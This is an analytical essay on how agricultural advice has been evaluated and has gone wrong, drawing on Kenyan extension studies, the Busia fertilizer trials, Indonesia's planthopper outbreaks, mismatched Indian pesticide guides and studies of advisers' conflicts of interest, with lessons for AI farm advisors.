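Gautam then collected such data for the Bank's evaluation department. In 1997 interviewers returned to the areas of the earlier surveys, traced 293 of the original households and 62 run by descendants, and added 241 replacements. Each pair of survey years had between 216 and 306 households in common, so Gautam could compare changes over time and remove the effect of anything fixed about a place, such as its soil. The model also included each area's average starting yield, because places that begin with low yields have more room to improve. The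 effect of extension was not statistically significant for any of the three pairs of years.

These data had gaps too, with no record of the supply of agents before 1982 and no farmers' reports in the 1982 survey of how the season had gone. Kenya had also introduced the system almost everywhere within about three years, so there were no comparable areas without it. Still, this was better evidence than a single survey, and the result was much closer to Gautam and Anderson's than to a 100% return.

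Kenya's agriculture ministry objected to the evaluation, arguing that there had been no proper baseline study, that farmers could not reliably compare services with those of 10 to 15 years earlier, and that the exercise was "academic". The evaluators replied that the 1982 and 1990 surveys did provide a baseline for production, and that farmers' recollections of contact with agents matched three independent surveys. They also pointed out that the ministry had agreed to run an assessment of farmers' views and then dropped it without explanation.

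The two sides also disagreed about a natural test of the service in 1996, when the Bank suspended its payments for most of the year and 60% of contact farmers noticed no change. The ministry said that a year was too short to see an effect and that other money might have filled the gap. The evaluators had met no official who knew of any such money, and added that if it existed, the Bank's funds had not been needed.

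The dispute mattered because the high estimates lent credibility to the Bank's policy in Africa. By the end of 1997, the Bank was supporting national programmes of this kind in 22 countries there, with total investment of more than $700 million.

### "No effect shown" does not mean "harm shown"

None of this shows that Kenya's agents gave harmful advice. In Gautam's data, areas with more extension had significantly worse productivity growth when the model left out starting yields. But the service had wasted money by putting most of its agents in the most productive areas. These had already adopted the main improvements, such as hybrid maize, and researchers had little new to offer them, while poorer areas were catching up. The apparent harm disappeared once the model included starting yields.

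A finding of "no significant effect" can be consistent with both a useful benefit and a serious loss. For example, a study might estimate that advice raised yields by 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6% loss to an 8% gain. A study would show harm only if the whole interval lay below zero and the comparison were fair. In Kenya, one of Gautam's analyses found a small positive link between extension and how much farmers harvested from given inputs, but it was only weakly significant and depended on how the model treated districts.

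An average effect near zero can also result from good advice to some farmers and bad advice to others. A national study of an AI advisor could find no overall effect even if everyone growing one minor crop was losing money from its advice.

A harmless service may still not be worth its cost. In 1996–97, Kenya spent about 876 shillings a year per farm family on extension, while farmers said they would pay an average of 346 shillings for the visits they wanted. Farmers may have understated what they would pay because they had always had the service free, so the gap does not prove that money was wasted. But the government had no good evidence that the service was worth more than farmers thought.

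Randomised trials avoid much of the problem with regional differences. *Can Smallholder Extension Transform African Agriculture?* (Deutschmann, Duru and colleagues, 2019) reports a 16% rise in profits from a trial in western Kenya, but the programme tested there tackled several constraints at once rather than providing advice alone.

### What an AI advisor's records would change

Kenyan supervisors could check an agent's route but had no record of what the agent told each farmer. With an AI advisor's logs, an agronomist could read a random sample of a few hundred answers in a week or so and judge their quality, so there is much less reason to count visits instead. If the deployer also records which model, documents and instructions were in use on each date, an investigator can tell whether a bad answer began with a particular update.

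Logs are also harder to stage than field visits. Gautam describes arriving at farms in a motorcade of three to five vehicles, usually to meet successful farmers who kept a diary for visiting dignitaries to sign. In one district with two donors, representatives of both came, and local officials were uneasy because they did not know which programme to praise. A deployer can still stage logs in much the same way by choosing which conversations to release, so an outsider has to draw the sample.

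But the log usually doesn't record what happens after the call, so it is still hard to tell how much the advice affected the harvest. The placement problem from Kenya also applies, because farmers with better phones, more schooling and more land may use the advisor more, and they would probably have had better harvests anyway. A government that opens an advisor to every farmer on the same day loses its comparison group, as Kenya did.

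Counts have become easier to produce, because an AI advisor tallies its users and questions automatically. These totals look like evidence of success, but they also include farmers whose crops failed. Wu, the sesame farmer in Chuzhou, would have counted as a loyal user for more than a year, and the total number of questions rose when he asked the app what had killed his crop.

The number of questions per farmer is just as ambiguous. A high number can mean that farmers find the answers useful, or that the first answer was too vague. When KrishokTech asks a farmer to name the crop, the advice becomes safer but the conversation gets longer. A manager who rewarded activity would encourage this good practice only by accident, and one who rewarded short conversations would discourage it.

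Digital Green's 2024 totals of FarmerChat users and questions are modern versions of visit counts. Its later comparison of model answers with expert advice was an improvement because it measured quality. The Pezego-HITL pilot went further in one respect by recording what extension officers changed in the drafts. But neither followed farmers to harvest. A sensible minimum would be for deployers to publish an error rate from an independently drawn sample next to every user total, since that doesn't require solving the attribution problem first.

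Better records also don't give farmers any power. In Kenya, public advisory services lacked both evidence of their results and consequences for poor ones, so it was easy to assume that fixing one problem would fix the other.

### When farmers can judge for themselves

A more optimistic view is that farmers can judge advice without evaluators. Feder and colleagues wrote that rural people know when something is relevant and effective. If so, farmers would stop using a poor AI advisor without a regulator's help.

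Decent evidence supports this. Kenya's campaign for hybrid maize began in 1965 with demonstrations and field days, and even among smallholders, half were growing it by 1977. Farmers also had a clear view of the training and visit system, which was built around fortnightly contact. The typical farmer wanted about three visits a year and help with complicated matters such as fertilizer and pests, but the agents mostly repeated simple advice about maize that many farmers had known for years.

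Farmers' actions are probably a better guide to their judgement than their answers to an interviewer. Among those in Gautam's survey who received advice at least once a year, 86% approved of it, but only about 40% had applied it. A shortage of money explains part of the gap. Gautam also suspected that farmers thought the advice was good but not meant for them, and noted that they were reluctant to criticise. Approval ratings in an app could mislead its deployer in the same way.

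Farmers can judge advice best when its effect is large, shows within a season and can be compared side by side. A new maize variety meets all three conditions, and a farmer can test it by planting a few rows next to the old one. In Burkina Faso, where the training-and-visit system encouraged small trials, Bindlish and Evenson found that 43% of farmers in its contact groups had tested seed treatment on a small area, and 83% had adopted it. Farmers can also tell straight away that advice is useless to them if it calls for a product they can't buy.

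Farmers judge advice much less reliably when it is meant to prevent harm. If a farmer sprays against a pest and no damage follows, she can't tell whether the spray worked or the pest was never going to be a problem. She could leave one strip unsprayed to find out, but few farmers would risk part of their crop to do so. Small, hidden losses and effects on the soil that take years to appear are just as hard for them to judge. They can judge advice that leads to a rare disaster like Wu's, but only afterwards.

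Farmers also need an alternative before they can drop an adviser, and Gautam found few in Kenya outside the government service. They can stop using an app more easily than they can get rid of a government agent. But a farmer who leaves after a bad season may never tell the deployer why, and if new users arrive faster than disappointed ones leave, the published number of users keeps rising.

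## Can official advice be wrong for years without anyone noticing?

Official farming advice can stay wrong for a decade or more. Sometimes nobody can see the mistake in the field, as with a fertilizer dose in Kenya. In Indonesia, people could see the rice dying but blamed the wrong cause. Deployers of AI advisors tend to treat a ministry's crop guide as the safe source, usually with good reason, because researchers have tested much of it.

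### A fertilizer package that raised yields and lost money

Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended hybrid seed and fertilizer for maize because the two had raised yields by 40% to 100% on experimental farms. Yet in Busia, a poor district in the west, only 37% of farmers in one sample had ever used fertilizer, and 24% had used it in the past year. Either the others were passing up an easy profit, or the advice didn't suit their farms.

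Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008), in *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, tested this in six field trials over three years, starting in July 2000. A Dutch charity, ICS, picked farmers at random from lists of school parents and measured out three small adjacent plots on each farm. In the first trials, one plot got nitrogen fertilizer when the maize was knee-high. Another got the ministry's full package, which added hybrid seed and a second fertilizer at planting. On the third, the farmer grew traditional seed without fertilizer. ICS paid for the inputs, and its staff helped to apply them and weighed each harvest. Because the plots on each farm had the same farmer, the same rain and roughly the same soil, comparing them avoided the regional differences that had confounded evaluations of Kenya's extension service.

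Later trials varied the amount of fertilizer. The ministry recommended one teaspoon per planting hole, but some extension agents recommended half, and many farmers used far less. For each dose, Duflo and colleagues calculated the return over the season:

return = (value of extra maize − cost of inputs) / cost of inputs

| Treatment | Average rise in yield | Average return | Results used for the return |
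|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon | 28% | +5% | 112 |
| ½ teaspoon | 48% | +36% | 202 |
| 1 teaspoon (official dose) | 63% | −11% | 274 |
| Full official package | 91% | −39% | 85 |

The ministry was right about yields, since its package nearly doubled the harvest. But for every 100 shillings spent on the package, the average farmer got back maize worth about 61 shillings. The results for different doses help explain how a bigger harvest can lose money. The second half-teaspoon of fertilizer doubled the fertilizer bill but added only about a third as much maize as the first.

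The loss on the full package is too large to put down to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 59% to one of about 18%. The evidence against the official one-teaspoon dose is weaker, because its interval runs from a 27% loss to a 6% gain. Duflo and colleagues also valued the maize at its peak price, just before the next harvest, so farmers who sold right after harvest would have done worse. They accepted that the package might be profitable for farmers who could provide other inputs it needs.

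Farmers who followed the advice in full bore the direct cost. Farmers probably also missed out on income, because the official advice didn't include the most profitable dose. On an average maize holding, half a teaspoon of fertilizer per hole would have added about 1,100 shillings to annual income after the cost of the fertilizer, which is more than a month's farm wages. A farmer who tried the full package, lost money and gave up on fertilizer would have missed that gain.

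The yield evidence behind the recommendation dates to at least 1993, so the advice had stood for about seven years before these trials began and 15 before the results appeared. To find the error, somebody had to weigh the harvest, price it and subtract the cost of the inputs. The error wasn't visible in the field, because the package plots grew more maize.

### Would tailored advice have been better?

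The Busia trials give little support to the idea that a single dose for a whole region is bound to fail. A farmer's education, land and experience with fertilizer did not predict the return. Among the sixty-one farmers who took part twice, a good return the first time did not predict a good one the second time. A better standard dose might therefore have fixed most of the problem. However, measurements from such small plots are noisy, so real differences between farms could have gone undetected.

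More recent evidence favours tailoring, but it comes from a computer simulation. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) compared an official package for maize in Mandya, Karnataka, India, with plans that an AI system wrote for each season from 2015 to 2024. Simulated yields averaged 8,110 kg per hectare under the official package and 9,262 kg, or 14% more, under the best version of the AI system. In the drought year of 2019, the official mid-June sowing date exposed the crop to dry weather at its most sensitive stage, whereas the AI plan moved sowing to 15 May.

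A real farmer should expect a smaller gain, because the AI system could run a plan through the simulator, see how the crop had done and revise the plan for the same season, up to four times. Balasubramaniam and colleagues also scored the plans on yield, not profit. One version added five tonnes of manure per hectare and deep tillage in 2019, and the score did not include their cost. An advisor built this way could repeat the Kenyan ministry's mistake, with a different plan for every farm.

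### Spraying that multiplied the pest

Indonesia's rice programme, BIMAS, supplied farmers with high-yielding seed, fertilizer, insecticide and credit from the 1960s. It told them to spray by the calendar, whether or not they had pests. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* (Thorburn, 2015) reports that farmers had little choice. Anyone who bought seed on credit from the village cooperative had to take the pesticides too, and in some areas village officials cut down the crops of farmers who had not planted the latest varieties. The government's pesticide subsidies rose from $50 million a year in the 1970s to more than $150 million in the mid-1980s. About 14,000 fieldworkers passed on the advice through the training-and-visit system.

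This policy helped one of the pests it was meant to control, the brown planthopper. This sap-sucking insect, about three millimetres long, had been so unimportant that the two main reference books on Asian rice pests in the 1960s had no picture of it. The female lays 200 to 400 eggs inside the rice plant, where sprays don't reach them. In an unsprayed field, a predatory bug eats many of the eggs, and spiders eat the young and the adults. Insecticide kills these predators, so the next planthoppers hatch into a field with few enemies.

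A small change in survival is enough to cause an outbreak. Suppose a pair of planthoppers produces 300 eggs. If predators leave two survivors, the population stays level. If they leave six, it triples every generation, or about every 22 days, and is 27 times as large after three generations.

By 1984, the entomologist Peter Kenmore had shown in the Philippines that spraying rice killed the planthopper's natural enemies and let it multiply. Chelliah and Heinrichs reported in *Factors Contributing to Brown Planthopper Resurgence* that pest numbers after spraying often far exceeded the economic injury level, the point at which the damage justifies the cost of control. Kenmore later told a magazine that nearly every recorded planthopper outbreak in the tropics was associated with insecticide (*Tarnished terrain*, India Environment Portal). That correlation alone would be weak evidence that spraying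 causes outbreaks, since farmers also spray because they see planthoppers. Experiments are more convincing because the researchers decide which plots to spray.

Indonesia's first serious planthopper infestation came in 1974–75, according to Asian Scientist's *Fast-Breeding Insect Devastates Java’s Rice*. Plant breeders responded with resistant rice varieties, which worked for a season or two until the pest adapted. Newer varieties then brought several quiet years, and Indonesia became self-sufficient in rice in 1984. The apparent success hid the problem that insecticide spraying was still increasing. Researchers found at around this time that insecticides can speed up the planthopper's adaptation to resistant plants. In 1985–86 the resistance broke down, and planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice in two seasons. Farmers lost their crops, and taxpayers had subsidised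 the insecticides that made the outbreak worse.

Even then, the government was slow to learn how bad the outbreak was. Local officials saw a severe outbreak as an embarrassment to their superiors, so the damage estimates shrank at each level of government. Thorburn recounts a story, popular among supporters of the later reforms, that farmers from President Suharto's home village appealed to his brother, which led the national planning agency to investigate. In October 1986, scientists took matchboxes of insects and spiders into the president's office to explain what was happening.

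The President of Indonesia's *Instruksi Presiden Republik Indonesia Nomor 3 Tahun 1986* (1986) followed on 5 November. It banned 57 named insecticide products on rice, though farmers could still use them on other crops. It allowed spraying only when other methods had failed and pest numbers had passed an economic threshold. It also defined resurgence as a rise in pest numbers caused by certain insecticides, mainly because they kill the pest's natural enemies. The instruction completely reversed the official advice about 12 years after the first serious infestation.

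Changing what farmers did took longer. The government first tried to spread the new advice through the training-and-visit system, but it spent the whole $4.19 million budget in seven months and reached less than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers targeted. A pilot of farmer field schools began in 1989. At these schools, about 25 farmers met weekly for a season, often to compare a plot sprayed according to ministry guidelines with one they managed from their own observations. Participants cut their spraying from an average of 2.8 times a season to less than once, and studies found that they had slightly higher yields and better returns than other farmers. Some of that difference may reflect who joined the schools.

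The decline in outbreaks also can't be attributed to the ban alone, because the same instruction promoted resistant varieties and coordinated planting, and the government was phasing out its subsidies. The improvement didn't last. The national programme ended in 1999, and by 2015 Thorburn reported that farmers were using more pesticides than ever and that serious outbreaks had returned. Much of the evidence for this comes from interviews and small surveys, because reliable figures were hard to get.

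### Crop guides that didn't match the register

In India, the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a research and campaign group, found a different kind of error by comparing public documents. The national regulator registers each pesticide for particular crops, while state agriculture departments and universities publish their own guides. CSE's *State of Pesticide Regulations in India* (Bhushan, Bhardwaj and Misra, 2013) compared the registrations with the guides for 11 crops.

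Punjab Agricultural University recommended 40 pesticides for wheat, 11 of which the regulator had not registered for that crop. Madhya Pradesh's guide had nine such pesticides out of 29, and Tamil Nadu's guide for rice had eight out of 30. Across the four state guides for wheat and the four for rice, 50 of the 228 recommendations, or 22%, were for pesticides not registered for the crop. The true share may be slightly lower. For example, Bhushan and colleagues list the fungicide pencycuron as registered for rice but also count it among Punjab's unregistered recommendations.

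A missing registration means that the regulator has not approved that use of a pesticide, which requires reviewing evidence on how well the product works on the crop and what residue it leaves. It doesn't prove that the pesticide is harmful or ineffective. Sometimes an adviser has no approved product to suggest. The National Academy of Agricultural Sciences' *Crop Grouping and Harmonization of Maximum Residue Limits* (2025) reports that 80% to 85% of India's crops have no registered pesticide, because manufacturers find it uneconomical to register products for minor crops. This is a reasonable excuse for recommending an unregistered pesticide in a guide on curry leaves, but a much weaker one for wheat, which has 38 registered pesticides, or rice, which has 78.

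The harm falls largely on people who never saw the guide. Consumers may eat residues for which nobody has set a safe limit on that crop. Importing countries may reject a shipment, which hurts exporters and the farmers who supply them. The farmer's field can look healthy, and official residue checks may also miss the problem. Down To Earth's *Unauthorised use of 4 highly hazardous pesticides, claims report* explains that monitoring follows the approved uses, so unapproved ones go largely unchecked. Some of the guides dated from 2011, but it is unclear how long the mismatches had existed before CSE looked for them.

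The government responded within months. In Lok Sabha's *Use of Harmful Pesticides* (2013), a written answer to the lower house of parliament on 30 April, a minister said that universities and state departments had been advised to align their recommendations with the approved uses. Lok Sabha's *Use of Pesticides* (2013), a second answer a week later, repeated the point. Neither answer included a deadline or specified who would check.

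The correction was incomplete. In August 2022 the Indian branch of Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against hazardous pesticides, reported that state departments and universities were still recommending four widely used chemicals for unapproved uses. One sign of progress is that Punjab Agricultural University's 2022–23 guide includes a list of banned and restricted pesticides, according to the trade publication AgroPages, but the list doesn't show whether the guide's recommendations now match the register.

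An undated page from Tamil Nadu Agricultural University (TNAU), *Stem borer*, recommends profenophos on rice, which was one of CSE's eight mismatches for the state. That advice may have been wrong from the start, and it is still wrong unless the regulator has since approved that use. The page also recommends phosphamidon, which was registered for rice when CSE checked, but nobody updated the page when that changed. A 2018 order required phosphamidon to be phased out by the end of 2020, according to the state government's *List of Pesticides Which Are Banned* (2021), and Rajya Sabha's *Review of Registered Pesticides Used in Agriculture* (2025) includes it among 49 banned pesticides.

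### How an AI advisor inherits the mistake

If a rice grower in Tamil Nadu asks an AI advisor about stem borers and the advisor's library contains that university page, a search would probably rank the page highly because it covers the right pest, crop and state. The answer could then include a banned insecticide. The dose might depend on which passage the search returned, because the page gives both 1,000 ml and 600 ml of phosphamidon per hectare. The page also tells farmers they can delay or skip spraying when natural enemies are present. If the software has put that line in a different passage, the farmer may get the chemical recommendation without this caution.

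A strong language model may have learned in training that phosphamidon is banned. But deployers often instruct the model to rely on the library because they don't want it to improvise. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) describes an Indian farm chatbot that reduces invented answers by relying on "expert-verified knowledge". This is sensible, but if the experts' document is wrong, the chatbot can repeat the error and still pass a test graded against the library.

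Old advice can also enter a model through its training data. *AgriLLM* (2024) describes a collection of more than 32 million questions that farmers asked India's government call centres from 2006 to 2023, with the experts' answers. An answer that was lawful in 2012 may recommend a product that is now banned, and developers can't simply delete that answer from a model that has learned from it. Singh and colleagues note that pesticide approvals and pest resistance change over one to three years, and that their system doesn't yet track how old its knowledge is.

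Mistakes in official advice often did limited damage because few farmers heard the advice or acted on it. Most farmers in Busia didn't use fertilizer. In India, Bhushan and colleagues found that universities and state departments reached few farmers, and that farmers mostly followed their dealers instead. A popular AI advisor could reach more farmers and get a larger share of them to follow its advice. Its deployer wants this when the advice is good, but it could also make bad advice more damaging.

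An AI advisor could also remove the local exceptions that limit the harm from an error in official advice. The Kenyan extension agents who recommended half a teaspoon instead of the official dose probably left their farmers better off, and they gave researchers an alternative to test. If every farmer gets the ministry's dose from the same advisor, fewer people will try anything else, and the error will be harder to discover.

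Developers can try to add local knowledge back. *AgriRegion* (2025) describes a system for North Carolina that searches more than 70,000 documents, including some from the state's extension service. Such a system can only find exceptions that somebody has written down, and an agent in Busia who tells farmers to use half a teaspoon may never have published that advice.

### Correcting the advice everywhere at once

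Supporters of central AI advisors can reply that an error in one shared system is much easier to correct than the habits of thousands of agents. Reza and colleagues explain that maintainers of KrishokTech, a Bangladeshi system, can replace a passage and rebuild the search index without retraining the language model. Every farmer who asks afterwards can get the new advice. Indonesia's government spent millions of dollars trying to pass on a correction through its field agents and reached hardly anyone.

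This advantage is greatest for errors like those in the Indian guides. A program could compare every recommended product with the national register each night and flag any mismatch for an agronomist. This would require a machine-readable register and some care with spellings, but no field trial.

Fast correction helps less when the error is hard to discover. If the harm per season stays the same, then:

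total harm = harm per season × (seasons until discovery + seasons until correction)

Suppose an error takes ten seasons to discover, and human advisers take five more to correct it. An AI advisor that can be corrected at once reduces the harm from 15 seasons to ten. But if three times as many farmers follow its advice, it does twice as much harm overall. In this example, the AI advisor does less harm than human advisers only if it has fewer than one and a half times as many followers, or if it also helps people discover the error sooner.

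Replacing one passage may not remove every copy of the mistake. Other deployers may have downloaded the same guide, and the old advice may remain in stored answers or in what a model learned in training.

Someone must also have the authority to change the advice. A charity that read about the Busia trials might hesitate to replace the ministry's dose with half a teaspoon, especially if it needs the ministry's support. A government that runs its own advisor could make the change in an afternoon, but it would have to admit that its guide was wrong. Indonesia's agriculture ministry could have withdrawn its spraying advice through its 14,000 fieldworkers, but it kept recommending routine sprays until the president intervened.

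## Do advisers who sell inputs recommend more of them?

Farmers in India mostly follow their dealers' advice rather than official guides, and a dealer earns more when a farmer buys more. The conflict-of-interest hypothesis is that advisers who profit from selling inputs recommend more of them than farmers need. If so, farmers with such an adviser would use more of everything the adviser's firm sells, buy more expensive products, and hear less about measures that earn the seller nothing, such as lower doses or waiting to see whether a pest gets worse.

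The evidence is mixed. Several studies suggest that advisers who sell inputs steer farmers towards chemicals and away from other methods, but the largest study found no sign that their clients use more pesticide overall.

### Where researchers found a difference

Early evidence that advisers who sell pesticides recommend more of them comes from California. Hall, Norgaard and True (1975), in *The Performance of Independent Pest Management Consultants*, studied cotton and citrus growers in the San Joaquin Valley. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer (2026), in *Conflicts of interest, risk aversion, and pesticide use in California agriculture*, report that growers in that study who were advised by salespeople spent twice as much on pesticides as those who paid an independent consultant. Vanzant (2014), in the law review article *A Modern Tale of the Fox Guarding the Hen House*, cites estimates that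 growers with independent advisers used up to 50% less pesticide and were just as profitable, which would mean that much of the extra spending was wasted.

However, the gap was already shrinking between 1970 and 1974. Part of it may also have existed because growers who hired independent consultants already wanted to spray less.

More recent European studies found smaller differences. Wuepper, Roleff and Finger (2020), in *Does It Matter Who Advises Farmers?*, surveyed 733 Swiss fruit growers who were fighting an invasive fruit fly. Growers advised by public extension services were 9–10% more likely to use preventive measures such as nets, while those advised by pesticide or input companies were 8–9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides. The researchers found similar results after adjusting for other differences between the growers, and judged that an unmeasured difference was unlikely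 to explain the results.

Pedersen and colleagues (2019, *Are independent agricultural advisors more oriented towards recommending reduced pesticide use than supplier-affiliated advisors?*) asked Danish advisers how often they recommended lower pesticide doses, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Advisers linked to suppliers scored 3.9, and independent advisers scored 4.3. The two groups had similar priorities and similar views of the environmental risks, so their economic incentives are a plausible explanation for the difference. But the difference is modest, and the advisers were describing their own behaviour.

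### Who counts the insects in Maryland

Many farmers decide whether to spray by scouting, which means checking how many pests a field has. A scout who works for a chemical dealer could exaggerate the count or recommend spraying too early. Lichtenberg and Berlind (2005), in *Does It Matter who Scouts?*, looked for signs of this in 1991 interviews with 123 Maryland field crop growers. Forty-seven of them used scouts trained and supervised by the public extension service. Most of the other 76 scouted their own fields or relied on a dealer's employees.

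Lichtenberg and Berlind modelled pesticides as something that prevents losses rather than something that makes plants grow:

share of crop saved = 1 − e^(−*a* − *bz*)

Here *z* is the number of standard doses per acre, *a* determines how much of the crop survives without pesticides, and *b* is how quickly extra doses reduce the damage. A farmer who wants the highest profit keeps adding doses until the crop saved by the next one would be worth only what that dose costs. When *b* is high, the farmer reaches that point sooner and buys less.

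For soybeans, *b* was about twice as high among growers with extension-trained scouts, so their demand for pesticide was significantly lower. Lichtenberg and Berlind found no significant difference for corn, small grains or alfalfa. The raw averages for three of the crops show something else too:

| Crop | Doses per acre, extension-trained scouts | Doses per acre, other growers | Pesticide spending per acre, extension-trained scouts | Pesticide spending per acre, other growers |
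|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 4.22 | 5.99 | $40.02 | $34.26 |
| Corn | 12.53 | 11.43 | $29.22 | $26.26 |
| Small grains | 3.09 | 2.93 | $5.69 | $4.92 |

Soybean growers with extension-trained scouts applied about 30% fewer doses but spent 17% more on pesticides, because they used more expensive ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that dealers push costly products, although these averages aren't adjusted for other differences between the farms.

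Soybeans may have stood out because they are the hardest of the four crops to scout. Insects can attack them over a long period, so someone has to check the field repeatedly, and the right decision depends on the plant's growth stage and the number of beneficial insects. Alfalfa and small grains need only one check a season, for one main pest. The hot, dry summer of 1991 also mattered, because it brought major outbreaks of two soybean pests. Corn borer numbers were about half the average that year, so Lichtenberg and Berlind drew no firm conclusion about corn.

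The study can't isolate the effect of a sales interest, because it puts dealers' scouts and farmers who scouted for themselves in the same group. The soybean result could come entirely from untrained farmers who overestimated their pests. But the study suggests that the choice of adviser matters most when a decision is difficult, which is also when a farmer is least able to check the advice.

### Nearly 600,000 crop-years in California

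California has unusually good data for testing whether advisers who sell inputs recommend more of them. The state requires farms to report their pesticide use, and since 2011 its counties have used a shared database that can include the name of each farm's state-licensed pest control adviser. Sales advisers work for chemical retailers, which offer their advice free and pay them partly by commission. Independent advisers charge a fee per hectare and sell no chemicals.

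Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer linked the two sets of records and looked up the advisers' employers on company websites, on professional networks and in obituaries. This gave them 592,069 crop-years (one crop in one field in one year) from 2012 to 2021. They adjusted for crop, county, year, field size, farm size and whether the field was organic. California's pesticide regulator funded the work.

Farmers with sales advisers used slightly less pesticide than farmers with independent advisers, mainly because they used less against plant diseases. They also used fewer patent-protected products, which usually cost more. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer compared the two groups on three measures of pesticide use for each of the ten best-represented crops. Clients of independent advisers used more in 11 of the 30 comparisons, clients of sales advisers used more in three, and there was no clear difference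 in the other 16.

The one exception was adjuvants, additives that help a spray spread, stick or avoid drifting. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Drivers of Agricultural Pesticide Use in California* reports that clients of sales advisers used 8.4% more adjuvant products per application, though not a greater total weight.

This small exception matters because the only increase was in adjuvants, a product that paid the seller well. Advisers and retailers told Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer that commissions depend on the profit from a sale, and that margins are small on pesticides but much larger on retailers' own adjuvants and microfertilizers. An anonymous adviser quoted by Vanzant likewise admitted that advisers look at which products will bring them the highest gross profit. The state's records don't cover microfertilizers, so nobody could check whether sales advisers recommended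 more of those too.

The records also omit fields that received no reportable chemicals all year. The data would therefore miss independent advisers' greatest successes if those advisers more often tell farmers not to spray at all. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer did not expect the omission to affect one group of advisers more than another. Any bias is probably small for crops that almost everyone sprays and larger for crops that can go untreated.

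In an earlier survey of California almond growers, Brodt, Zalom and colleagues (2005) concluded that insecticide spraying did not depend on the type of adviser, but Vanzant cites the same survey as evidence of harm. In winter, 70% of growers with company advisers sprayed, compared with 62% of those with independent advisers. The gaps in May and July were similar, at eight and nine percentage points.

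The survey is too imprecise to support either reading. It covered 453 growers, nearly two-thirds of whom mainly used company advisers. If about 300 had company advisers and 150 had independent ones, the 95% confidence interval for the winter gap would run from about −1 to +17 percentage points, which is consistent with either no difference or a fairly large one.

### Advisers who fear blame

Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer tested a rival explanation, which they call the risk aversion hypothesis. An adviser who earns nothing from the sale may still recommend too much spraying for fear of being blamed for an outbreak.

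Suppose a pest has a 2% chance of wiping out a $1,000 crop, and a $30 spray would prevent it. The farmer's average loss without spraying is $20, so skipping the spray saves $10 on average. But if the adviser would lose a client worth $2,000 after an outbreak, advising against the spray costs the adviser $40 on average. The client is unlikely to fire anyone over one unnecessary spray, so recommending it is safer for the adviser.

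One can put both motives into a single condition. An adviser gains from recommending a spray when

*m* + *pB* > *k*

where *m* is the commission, *p* is the chance of an outbreak without the spray, *B* is what the adviser loses if blamed for it, and *k* is what the adviser loses in goodwill by costing the client money. The conflict-of-interest hypothesis is about *m*, and the rival hypothesis is about *B*.

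To test the idea, Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer compared different kinds of pest. Insects and plant diseases can spread quickly and ruin a crop before anyone reacts. Weeds are easy to see and spread slowly, so an adviser can nearly always deal with them later. An adviser who fears crop loss would therefore be expected to recommend more insecticide and fungicide but not more herbicide, whereas one who wants commissions would be expected to recommend more of all three.

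Farms that employed a full-time adviser used considerably more pesticide against insects and diseases, but less herbicide, than clients of sales or independent advisers. Fear may explain the heavier use against insects and diseases, since a farm employee blamed for an outbreak may lose their job, while an independent adviser loses one client. Farm employees may also care more about their employer's crop. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer call their interpretation tentative because they had not predicted which group would be the most cautious.

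The blame hypothesis also changes what the main California result means. If sales and independent advisers both recommend too much because they fear blame, comparing them will show little difference even though both give poor advice. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer cite an earlier suggestion that independent advisers are more exposed, because they may lack the liability insurance that chemical distributors provide for their staff. If that makes them more fearful, commissions could increase spraying among sales advisers' clients while fear increased it among independent advisers' clients, and the two effects could cancel out in the comparison.

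Heavier spraying also doesn't prove that the advice was bad. A household that could not survive losing its crop might sensibly pay an average of $10 to avoid a 2% chance of ruin. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer had no data on pest numbers or yields, so they could not say which group came closest to the right amount of spraying.

Removing commissions would not prevent excessive recommendations driven by fear of blame, which could affect even an AI advisor with no connection to a seller. A ministry that runs one might adjust it to recommend spraying whenever there is doubt, because a missed outbreak is more likely to make the news than an unnecessary spray.

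### What Beijing's plant doctors wrote and what growers heard

The closest comparison for small farmers comes from the outskirts of Beijing, where growers can take a sick plant to a free clinic. An extension worker trained as a "plant doctor" diagnoses the problem and writes a prescription. Some plant doctors own an input shop, work in one or run their clinic beside one, while others have no link to a business.

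Wan, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Conflicts of Interests When Connecting Agricultural Advisory Services with Agri-Input Businesses*, analysed 33,828 prescriptions that 54 plant doctors wrote from 2014 to 2016. Plant doctors with business links recommended synthetic pesticides about as often (64% of cases) as those without (66%). An earlier study of Chinese prescriptions by Zhang and colleagues also found little difference.

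Wan and colleagues then interviewed 263 growers, whose main crop typically covered about a quarter of a hectare. The growers remembered getting pesticide advice in 96% of cases when the plant doctor had business links, and in 78% when the doctor did not. Doctors without business links were also more likely to advise them to monitor the pest. The prescriptions showed a smaller gap in monitoring advice in the same direction, but they did not show the difference in pesticide advice.

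Plant doctors may recommend some pesticides verbally without writing them down. Wan and colleagues suggest that some do this because the products work but are not registered for a minor crop. Memory could also explain some of the gap, because advice that ended in a purchase is easier to remember, and nearly all growers who saw a doctor with business links bought the recommended products at or next to the clinic. The interviewed growers were also clients of only 16 plant doctors, so the habits of a few doctors could account for much of the gap.

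An AI advisor's text log would include all of its advice, but not what a field agent or dealer adds when passing it on.

Wan and colleagues found no effect on profits. Growers averaged $21,588 in profit per hectare per season with business-linked doctors and $22,293 with the others. But profits varied so much between farms that the study could easily have missed a large loss. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly $12,000 lower to $11,000 higher for clients of business-linked doctors, or about half the average profit in either direction.

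The share of visits that end in a pesticide recommendation also doesn't account for how often growers visit. Growers went to business-linked doctors about twice as often, so they could have received twice as many pesticide recommendations a year even if every consultation were identical. But the two groups had similar plant protection costs, which is evidence against widespread unnecessary selling.

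### Why the studies might disagree

None of these studies assigned advisers to farmers at random, so differences between the farmers may explain some of the results. Surveys in California suggest that farmers who rely heavily on pesticides tend to choose sales advisers. In a simple comparison, this would make sales advice look more harmful than it is, and it may have done so in the 1970s. It also makes the recent California result more surprising, because sales advisers' clients would be expected to use more pesticide even if the advice had no effect.

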